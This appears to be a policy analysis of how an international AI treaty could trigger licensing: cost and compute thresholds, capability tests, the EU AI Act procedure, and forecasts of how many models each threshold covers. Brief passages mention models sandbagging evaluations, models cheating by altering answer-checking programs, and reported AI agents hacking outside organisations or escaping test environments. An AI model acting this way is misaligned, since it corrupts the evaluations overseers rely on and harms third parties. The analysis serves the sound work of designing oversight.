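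As chips get cheaper, a fixed dollar trigger lets developers use more compute without a license. This is useful if governments want a small regulator to focus on the few largest projects. If they are worried about what models can do, it moves the threshold in the wrong direction, because a 10^26 FLOP model is no safer when the chips that trained it were cheap. Heim and Koessler accept that cheaper compute may be a reason to raise a threshold, but point out that regulators who do so accept more risk. With a dollar trigger, governments would make that choice in advance, and chip prices would determine how fast the compute threshold rose. Training methods improve over the same period, so the capability of models below the threshold would grow even faster than their compute.

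### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, and its cost depends on the price of each hour:

| Price of one H100-hour | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $2 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
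| $3 | $210 million | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

These illustrative prices show how sensitive the trigger is to the hourly price. A $100 million threshold covers this run only where an hour costs more than about $1.42.

Cost estimates for the same training run can differ even at the same hourly price, because they also depend on how many chip-hours the run is assumed to need. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million for a run of this size, assuming $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called rather optimistic. At that price, 70 million chip-hours would cost $126 million. Their total implies only about 39 million chip-hours, which would require utilisation of more than 70% at 16-bit precision, above the usual range.

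Utilisation also changes who crosses the threshold. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $94 million for a developer that achieves 60% utilisation and about $280 million for one that achieves 20%. Only the less efficient developer would need a licence, whereas a FLOP threshold would treat both the same because they do the same amount of training.

### Pricing the same run in different countries

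California could refer to "average market prices" because its developers buy compute in much the same market. A treaty would need rules for comparing costs across currencies and economic systems, and some rules would be much easier to audit than others.

Exchange rates are among the easier problems. A run that costs 600 million units of a currency trading at seven to the dollar costs about $86 million at the market rate. But if four units buy as much at home as a dollar buys in America, the run costs $150 million at purchasing power parity, the rate that adjusts for local prices. The market rate makes more sense for chips, which are traded internationally, and purchasing power parity makes more sense for local wages. The treaty could name one rate, such as the previous year's average market rate, which anyone could check against published figures. The rule would work badly only where a government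 keeps its official rate far from the market one.

An adjustment for inflation is just as easy to audit, since statistics offices publish price indices, but choosing the index is harder. SB 1047 used California's consumer prices. If these rose 3% a year, a $100 million threshold would become $134 million after ten years. Compute has been getting cheaper, which already loosens a threshold set in dollars, and this adjustment would loosen it further. An index of compute prices would instead hold the threshold at roughly the same amount of compute, but members would have to agree on who compiles it.

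The cost of a training run on a company's books depends on whether the company rents or owns its chips, and on how it depreciates the ones it owns. A developer that trains for 98 days on 30,000 H100s uses about 70 million chip-hours. If it rents the chips at $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million. If it buys them at about $31,300 each, it spends roughly $940 million, but it will use them for other work afterwards. Spreading the purchase price over three years puts the run's share at $84 million, and spreading it over five years puts it at $50 million. The company could therefore reduce the official cost of the run by choosing a longer life for its chips, without changing the run itself.

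An accounting rule could fix this. The treaty could set one accounting lifetime for all chips or, like SB 1047, value every developer's computing power at the market rental price, whether or not the developer rents it. Financial auditors could check the number of chips and their purchase dates against invoices. Foreign governments would want some assurance that the auditors were independent. The Senate version of Illinois's SB 315 bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer. But both this version and SB 1047 require only developers already above the threshold to hire an auditor. A treaty would also need audits of developers that claim to be just below it.

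Prices within a corporate group are harder to check. A technology company might charge its own AI laboratory $1 an hour for chips that it rents to outsiders for $3, which would lower the stated cost of our run from $210 million to $70 million. Tax authorities require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed on, which is called the arm's-length principle. They could audit the laboratory's bills too, but few unrelated companies rent 30,000 chips for three months, so there may be little to compare the price with. The authorities would also have to share confidential tax records with other governments.

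State subsidies can reduce what a developer pays for a training run. At about 1 kW per chip, including cooling, the run uses 70 million kWh, which costs $7 million at 10 cents per kWh, so even free electricity would save only about 5% of a $140 million run. Discounted chips or cheap state loans to buy them could save far more. A rule could require developers to add subsidies back into the cost, but auditors would need to see loan terms and government contracts. Trade disputes over subsidies also often take years, while a training run may be over in three months.

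If a ministry owns a state laboratory's chips, building and power station, and the staff are civil servants, a training run has no market price and the laboratory has no revenue. The only workable rule is then to count the chip-hours and multiply them by an assumed price. An accountant couldn't audit the count from the ministry's books alone. Inspectors would have to visit the site, with the same access they would need to check a FLOP threshold.

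Export controls distort prices in the other direction. When a government stops its companies from selling advanced chips to a rival country, chips there become scarcer and more expensive. If an H100-hour cost $3 there and $1 elsewhere, a $100 million threshold would equal 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the restricted country and 1.4 × 10^26 in the others. The country that already had trouble buying chips would face a threshold three times as strict. Using a world price would remove this difference on paper. Auditors could take that price from public offers in open markets instead of investigating what somebody paid for smuggled chips.

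Most of these fixes lead to a single reference price. If the treaty valued every H100-hour at $2, it would no longer matter who owned the chips, how fast they lost value or which government had paid for them. But a $100 million threshold would then equal 50 million H100-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Inspectors would have to count chips and hours, which is most of the work of checking FLOP. Members would also have to agree on a new price whenever the market moved, and if they left it at $2, the threshold would no longer loosen by itself. Revenue would be more useful to a treaty than cost. As in the American states, it could determine how much testing and auditing a company has to pay for once its model is above the compute threshold.

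## Capability triggers and hybrids of compute and capability

Training compute and spending measure what goes into a model, but governments mostly worry about what the model can do. A capability trigger would base licensing on those abilities directly. For instance, a treaty could require a licence for any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, however little compute it took to train.

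### The case for measuring capability

Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its capability, and capability predicts its risk, but each relationship is imprecise. A capability test relies only on the last one, so its measurement is closer to the harm. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, though still an imperfect one.

A capability trigger would also catch efficient models. If better methods let a developer reach a dangerous skill with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP threshold misses the model until someone lowers the number, but a test for the skill still detects it. The same is true when a small model learns the skill from a larger one or acquires it through post-training that uses little compute.

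Erben and colleagues think pre-training compute has become less correlated with capability because of synthetic data, self-play and longer reasoning before each answer. Developers also update their models so often that it is hard to say when an updated model has become a new one. A test of the finished model measures the combined effect of these techniques, so nobody has to decide how much compute to assign to each.

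### Why a treaty can't rely on tests alone

Developers can try to forecast a model's abilities before training it, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. A treaty can therefore use a capability trigger to require a licence to release a model, but not to start training it.

That leaves a gap, because a model can do harm before release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Regular tests during training would narrow the gap, but foreign inspectors would need access to unfinished models.

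Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but one who allows 20 and counts any success as a pass has a 64% chance of recording a pass (1 − 0.95^20, if the attempts are independent). Small changes in a task's wording can also alter the result, and a tester who fine-tunes the model first may bring out skills that a plain test misses.

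Proving that a model lacks a skill is even harder. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be 3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing every time. An attacker who made 100 attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Scoring rules can also determine whether a model needs a licence. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model sometimes cheats, for instance by altering the program that checks its answers. Its time horizon might be 20 hours if the testers count those attempts as failures and 60 hours if they count them as successes. If a treaty required a licence at 40 hours, the model would need one only if the testers counted cheating as success.

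Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. Once the best models complete nearly every task in a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, and someone has to write a harder one. Treaty members would then have to agree on which score in the new test matches the old threshold, and a government whose companies were close to that threshold would have a stake in the decision. A FLOP count does not have this problem, although the same count corresponds to a more capable model as methods improve.

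Governments would also have to accept one another's test results. A developer that wants to avoid a licence would want a low score, and its government may too, but a rival government may want a high one. Heim and Koessler note that companies can choose favourable tests or have a model deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A deceptive model might sandbag without the company's knowledge. A secret test is harder to prepare for, but the other side must trust a result it can't reproduce. Sharing a serious cyber test may mean sharing the working attack methods it contains.

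### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter, followed by tests. They argue that compute is a crude measure and so should trigger only light, reversible duties, with more burdensome ones justified by measures that track the risk more closely. After the tests, the developer can drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. For AI, Erben and colleagues suggest using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of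 capability over time.

This argument supports a reporting threshold better than a licensing one, because notification is a small burden, while a licence requirement can stop a project before anyone has tested the model. A treaty that closely followed Heim and Koessler's reasoning would have to approve training fairly quickly, subject to conditions on security and testing, and leave the harder decision until the test results are in. Governments that think training itself is dangerous would not accept this.

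A compute filter also exempts every model below the threshold from the capability tests, so a treaty needs a separate way to bring in efficient models.

Experts disagree about how much weight compute should carry. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They ran the survey in September and October 2024 and invited 379 people, 268 from the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest from AI research. Of those invited, 166 took part, though many skipped some questions.

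| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute | 0.28 |

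The last statement divided respondents more than any other in the survey. People in the private sector averaged −0.17 on the use of compute to select systems for scrutiny, and everyone else averaged 0.79. Private-sector respondents may have wanted to avoid regulation or known more about how developers were changing their methods. The results are consistent with either explanation. The same group was less worried about the limits of model evaluations, at 0.67 against 1.46.

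These figures are only a rough guide for a treaty. About 61% of the respondents who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they caution that their questions may have implied that they were. They also defined a capability threshold to include the safeguards suitable for that capability, so respondents who agreed with it did not necessarily agree that a test score should trigger a licence. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 said compute should complement other thresholds, three thought it sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed its use.

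### The EU's hybrid

The *EU AI Act* already uses both compute and capability to trigger duties, though these are lighter than a licence. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Heim and Koessler quote the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. The legal test therefore concerns capability, and compute serves as evidence. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Commission can change.

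The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its status. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.
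3. The Commission can designate other models, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. It can also designate a model whose developer failed to notify it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the alerts add to the monitoring that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, does itself.
4. After six months, the developer of a designated model may ask for a new assessment, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months.
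5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute (or the cost, duration or energy use of training), and the types of input and output. Heim and Koessler list the others, which are capabilities, the number of registered end users, and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Annex sets no score or weighting, so the Commission has wide discretion.

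This system now has its people and powers in place. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission did not name the companies, and being questioned does not mean that a company broke the law.

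As of mid-October 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a designation, a successful rebuttal, or the list that Article 52 requires. The EU therefore offers a detailed procedure but, so far, no evidence of how that procedure works in a disputed case.

### Two cases under a treaty

A treaty could use the same structure but require a licence where the EU imposes duties. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a larger run would have to apply before training, but the treaty's technical body could exempt the run if the run's design showed that it was harmless. For models below the threshold, any member could alert the technical body, which would test the model and designate it if it reached a capability level that members had agreed in advance. The developer would then need a licence to keep offering the model or to train it further.

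A company trains an efficient general-purpose model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so it needs no licence and starts selling access. A foreign government's testing institute then reports that the model broke into 12 of 40 simulated company networks. The developer had recorded only two successes on the same networks.

The technical body would first have to find out whether the score rose only because the institute had allowed more attempts or given the model better tools. It would rerun the test with fixed rules for attempts and tools. If the score was still higher, the body would designate the model, and the company would have to apply for a licence. The licence could restrict access to vetted customers. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar with Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance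 In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic limited the model to selected partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt.

If the company had published the model's parameters, designation would come too late for the copies people had already downloaded. It could still apply to new versions and to firms that run the model for customers, but it would no longer prevent attackers from getting the capability.

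EU law might handle a small model with one dangerous skill worse than the treaty would. The Commission would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the model could be mediocre at everything else. According to Mondaq, the Act treats offensive cyber capabilities as relevant to systemic risk, so the Commission would have an argument for designating a model with those capabilities. But equivalence becomes harder to show as the frontier advances, even though the small model remains as dangerous. A treaty would do better to name the skill and the level that matters.

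Suppose a weather institute wants to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, to train a model that predicts wind, rain and temperature from satellite readings. The EU's presumption would not cover the model, because a general-purpose model, as defined in *Annex XIII*, must be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A treaty threshold that applied to all training runs would cover it.

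Here the technical body could decide before training starts, because the institute can show what data it will use and that the model will produce only weather forecasts. Inspectors could check samples of the data during the run, and the release would end if the institute trained the model on anything else. These checks are necessary because a government could describe a secret language model as a weather project.

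If the institute worked on proteins instead of weather, the model's narrow purpose would not show that it was safe. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology at all. Researchers know less about how biological models improve with scale, data quality matters more, and specialised tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. A protein model above 10^25 FLOP would be unusual, and the technical body should refuse to release it without a biological risk assessment. Most biological tools of concern would be far below the threshold, where only an alert or a separate rule for biology could cover them.

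The technical body can exempt a model above the compute threshold from licensing before training, because that decision relies on the model's data and design. It can designate a model below the threshold for licensing only after training, because that decision requires test results. A hybrid trigger is therefore better at exempting harmless large projects than at stopping dangerous small ones in time.

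### Who designates

The Commission can act alone because it has legal authority over the EU market. Governments in a treaty would probably not give a rival that power. A government that could designate foreign models by itself might allege a dangerous result just to delay a competitor's product, and the investigation could expose the competitor's secrets. But if every member had to agree, the developer's own government could block any designation.

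Negotiators could reduce both problems by separating the accusation from the decision. Any member could raise an alert, but it would have to hand over the test, the full records of the model's attempts, and the settings it used. Experts from third countries would then repeat the test, perhaps in a neutral data centre of the kind Harack describes, so that only the result left the building. Secret intelligence could justify a test but not replace one. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey supported independent checks of this kind, rating verification by accredited third parties at 1.28 and by state actors at 0.89, though neither statement was about rival governments.

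Even a failed accusation can do damage if the model stays off the market during the investigation. The treaty could let the developer keep serving existing customers unless a first test confirms the result, and give the technical body 30 days to finish. The 30 days should start only when the experts have full access to the model, because otherwise a guilty developer could delay access until the time ran out. Members could also limit how many alerts each may raise in a year.

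A group of allies could abuse the power to release models from licensing by exempting one another's projects, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. Publishing the reasons for each release and giving it an expiry date would make this harder to hide, although some of the reasons would involve trade secrets.

If governments can't agree on who should designate models for licensing, they could drop designation, set a lower compute threshold, and release harmless projects from the licensing requirements. More developers would have to apply, and some efficient models would still fall below the threshold. But inspectors could check most of the evidence before training, and no government could use a disputed test to single out a rival's model.

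## The thresholds proposed and how many models each would cover

Even a hybrid trigger needs an initial compute threshold. Published proposals set the threshold for oversight anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold for prohibition anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### The proposals side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four recent plans: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. Aguirre wants governments to block AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, while developers keep building AI tools. Scholefield and colleagues list older thresholds from Miotti and Akash Wasil, from Robert Trager and colleagues, from Tolga Bilge, and from the campaign group PauseAI.

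| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Prohibition above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22, approval and monitoring | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25, licence | 10^27 | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
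| Aguirre | 10^25, licence | 10^27 | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes decide | No fixed number | None given |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | None given | None given |
| Bilge | 10^23, joint international laboratory only | 2.5 × 10^25 | None given |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | None given | None given |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | None given | None given |

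Scholefield and colleagues deliberately set no threshold in the conditional treaty they proposed in March 2025. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. Members would have to pause any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would make no exception for a joint international laboratory. Negotiators would not have to agree on a number, but governments would have to sign without knowing how many of their companies the treaty would cover.

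The proposals use no common method to set their thresholds. Miotti is an author of two plans, one that starts oversight at 10^21 FLOP and another that starts it at 10^25, ten thousand times higher.

Aguirre wants to limit computing speed because a model that runs very fast could be dangerous even if it was trained with a modest amount of compute. His ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. At that speed, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could write more than 100 million tokens a second.

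A speed limit also restricts training if it applies to the training cluster. At 50% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s performs about 10^27 FLOP in eight months, so Aguirre's two ceilings roughly agree. The ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* would allow only about 10^26 FLOP in the same time, so the speed limit would constrain developers well before the ban at 10^27 FLOP.

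### Where existing models fall

The next table shows what each plan would mean for a developer who wanted to train a new general-purpose model as large as one of these.

| Model and estimated training compute | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24 | Banned | Below the ban | No licence |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10^24 | Banned | Below the ban | No licence |
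| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI), 5 × 10^24 | Banned | Below the ban | No licence |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | Banned | Banned | Licence |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Banned | Banned | Licence |
| Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Banned | Banned | Licence |
| GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 | Banned | Banned | Licence, close to the ban |

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Their draft sets a separate limit on post-training, which would make these models hard to improve. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which was about a fifth of the model's total training compute and eight times the draft's limit for a single run.

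When Aguirre published his plan in March 2025, its proposed ban threshold of 10^27 FLOP was about twice the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok-3's. The largest runs now use about as much compute as the threshold.

### Why start low

The fullest defence of a low threshold is *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising catastrophic risk. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself.

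Scaling laws predict a model's error, not its abilities, so they don't settle where to set the threshold. To predict abilities, a forecaster would have to connect the error to scores on some test, then show that the test reflects real work, which is notoriously difficult. The laws also assume that methods and data quality stay fixed, but developers are improving both quickly.

MIRI also thinks existing models may be close to some of the capabilities it fears. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports that AI was speeding up work inside the companies. Automated AI research is a particular concern because the draft relies on restricting research into better algorithms. If many people had a model that could do such research, inspectors would find it harder to verify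 compliance.

MIRI estimated that a treaty would take one to two years to take effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after one year what 3 × 10^24 achieved when the drafters chose the number, and after two years what 9 × 10^24 did. The ban would then allow models about as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and as a model just under the EU threshold after two.

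MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It calls the 10^24 threshold a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available at signature, and doesn't claim that the threshold is safe. The lower threshold of 10^22 is a further gamble that secret research after signature won't make even the unmonitored runs below it dangerous.

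The argument from caution would support 10^23 as well as 10^24, and MIRI says it is not tied to its numbers. The choice seems to have been based on existing models. Scher and colleagues picked a level slightly below near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3, which they did not consider dangerous, and added some room for better methods.

### Why start higher

Aguirre shares much of MIRI's fear. He thinks AI that matches people at most mental work could arrive within a few years, and that a superhuman version would be uncontrollable. Yet the threshold for his ban is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, seemingly because he has more trust in regulation below the ban. There, he would require extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone built or released the most dangerous systems, and would make developers strictly liable for the harm those systems cause.

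Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI reliably act on human values, so an official reviewing an application for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would not know what evidence to ask for. If they are right, a licensing band from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP offers little protection. But a ban at 10^24 FLOP gives up many models that officials could have approved safely if the objection is wrong.

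The safety record so far supports a higher threshold. MIRI concedes that the frontier models available when it wrote, which were trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". Developers have since trained models with nearly 10^27 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, although the EU is investigating cases in which AI agents hacked outside organisations.

The longer the threshold must go without revision, the less this record supports a higher ban. At MIRI's rate of threefold a year, better methods would make up the thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 in a little over six years. Someone who considers today's largest models safe could therefore still accept a limit of 10^24 if it had to stand for six years. If members could reliably revise the limit every year, the same person could start at about 3 × 10^26.

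MIRI also accepts that setting the threshold too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". The draft limits this loss by letting people keep their existing models. Its technical body could also make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ban's threshold. The world would mostly lose better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets, and the loss of the American lead in AI.

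Low limits are also harder to monitor. MIRI agrees but gave this little weight. Its draft begins monitoring at groups of 16 H100s, though MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor groups that small.

A reader who commented on MIRI's post took the objection further. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, anyone could train one on a single H100 in little more than a day. The reader thought a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce, and that governments should look for a plan that does not depend on it. This is a good reason not to promise more than inspectors can check, but it does not make larger runs any safer, and governments may be unable to enforce any limit low enough to be safe.

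Another reader warned that legislators might dismiss 10^24 because the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's is a hundred times higher. The reader suspected that those thresholds were set more by political feasibility than by safety analysis, and the MIRI author who replied agreed. If they are right, a negotiator can cite the EU's threshold as a precedent for 10^25, but not as evidence of where danger begins.

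### Forecasting the number of models

A licensing body also has to be able to handle the applications. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They begin with the total compute that developers will have and then divide it among models of different sizes:

1. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold, which they count three times as heavily, and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023.
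2. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users, experiments and other work.
3. They assume that the year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. In 2020, GPT-3 took about 46%.
4. They divide the compute by model size as developers did from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%, those in the next tenfold band get about 9%, and so on down.
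5. They draw models at random from each band until its compute runs out, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times with different inputs.

The historical data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. To enter the list, a model must be highly cited, expensive, widely used, the best at some task, or historically important. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

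The table gives the median forecasts and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the simulations. The middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only models released in that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
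| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

An absolute threshold covers more new models each year than the year before. The median number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

In the forecasts, a threshold ten times higher would cover about the same number of models roughly two years later. The forecast is 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028. If the pattern also holds for lower thresholds, about 97 models would have exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025, which is near the top of the range that Scher and colleagues counted.

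The forecast depends more on how compute is divided among models than on the growth rate. When Kumar and Manning give the faster growth rate less or more weight, the median for the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2028 moves only between 150 and 195 models. When they assign much more compute to models well below the frontier, it rises to 359, with a range of 205 to 637. They tested this because Epoch AI's list probably misses many smaller models. A 10^25 FLOP model will be one of the smaller ones by 2028, so the real number is more likely to be above the median than below it.

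### How the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell within the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had already used those years to choose the inputs, which weakens the test. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 is also close to the 24 that Epoch AI found, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match GPT-4o.

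Actual counts from after the fitted period are a better test. By April 2025, Epoch AI had found about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. If developers had kept up that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median of 45 but within the range. However, two months is a short period to extrapolate from.

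Epoch AI separately projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. This is also broadly compatible with the two-year interval, which would give about 165 by the end of that year, with a wide range on either side. But both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement adds little evidence for either.

Forecasts for 2026 are hard to verify because developers who keep their models' parameters secret mostly do not disclose training compute either. The outside estimate of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with a forecast of zero to five models above 10^27 by the end of the year, but an estimate for one model does not help count the many smaller ones between 10^25 and 10^26. A treaty would improve the data because developers would have to state their training compute when they applied for a licence.

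### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Kumar and Manning also forecast counts for a relative threshold. A regulator might, for instance, record the training compute of the largest model at the start of each quarter and cover every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much. Developers would know the threshold before starting a training run.

The number of models covered then stays about the same, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. A higher threshold, at about a third of the largest training run, would cover six to eight models a year, and a lower one, at about a thirtieth, would cover 20 to 24.

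Simple arithmetic shows why the count is stable. Suppose developers use a total of T FLOP for training in a year, and the largest model takes a share s of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get 0.9 × T between them. A typical model in this band uses s × T ÷ √10, taking the geometric mean of the band's limits. The number of models is therefore

0.9 × T ÷ (s × T ÷ √10) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

Total training compute, T, cancels out, so its growth does not change the number of models in the band. That number depends only on the share of T used to train the largest model. It is about six if the share is half and about 57 if the share is 5%.

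A steady workload would make staff and budgets easier to plan, but the threshold would keep rising even if the danger did not. The median forecast is that three models will exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be above 10^27. A developer could then train a 10^26 model without a licence, although the same run would have needed one in 2025. Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from how close it is to the frontier.

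The count is also stable only while the largest training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning set the largest model of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below the largest of 2023, and the number of models within a factor of ten was 31, twice the usual figure. More developers catch up when the largest runs stop growing. A treaty that banned runs above 10^27 FLOP would deliberately stop that growth. A relative threshold at a tenth of the largest legal run would then stop rising at 10^26 FLOP and behave like an absolute one, with more models above it each year.

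### From models to developers and countries

Kumar and Manning adjust their counts for national law in ways that a treaty would not need. They note that the EU cannot regulate a model released only in China, and that some image and video models may not count as general-purpose. A treaty with both as members and a threshold for all training runs would cover both kinds of model. The forecast leaves out models that developers never release, though a developer that needs a licence before training would have to apply for those too.

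The number of new models each year gives a rough idea of the licensing body's workload. The median forecast for 2028 is 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP, 34 above 10^26 and 17 above 10^27. If each application took one team of experts three months, the body would need 12 teams at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and four or five at 10^27.

The workload under the draft by Scher and colleagues is much harder to estimate, because a run of 10^22 FLOP costs only about $14,000 at $2 per H100-hour and few models of that size would enter a list of notable ones. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve each run above that level in writing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in less than four minutes, far faster than anyone could inspect it. The draft would let the technical body presume approval for some kinds of activity and agree to small changes in advance, and the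 body would probably have to use both powers heavily.

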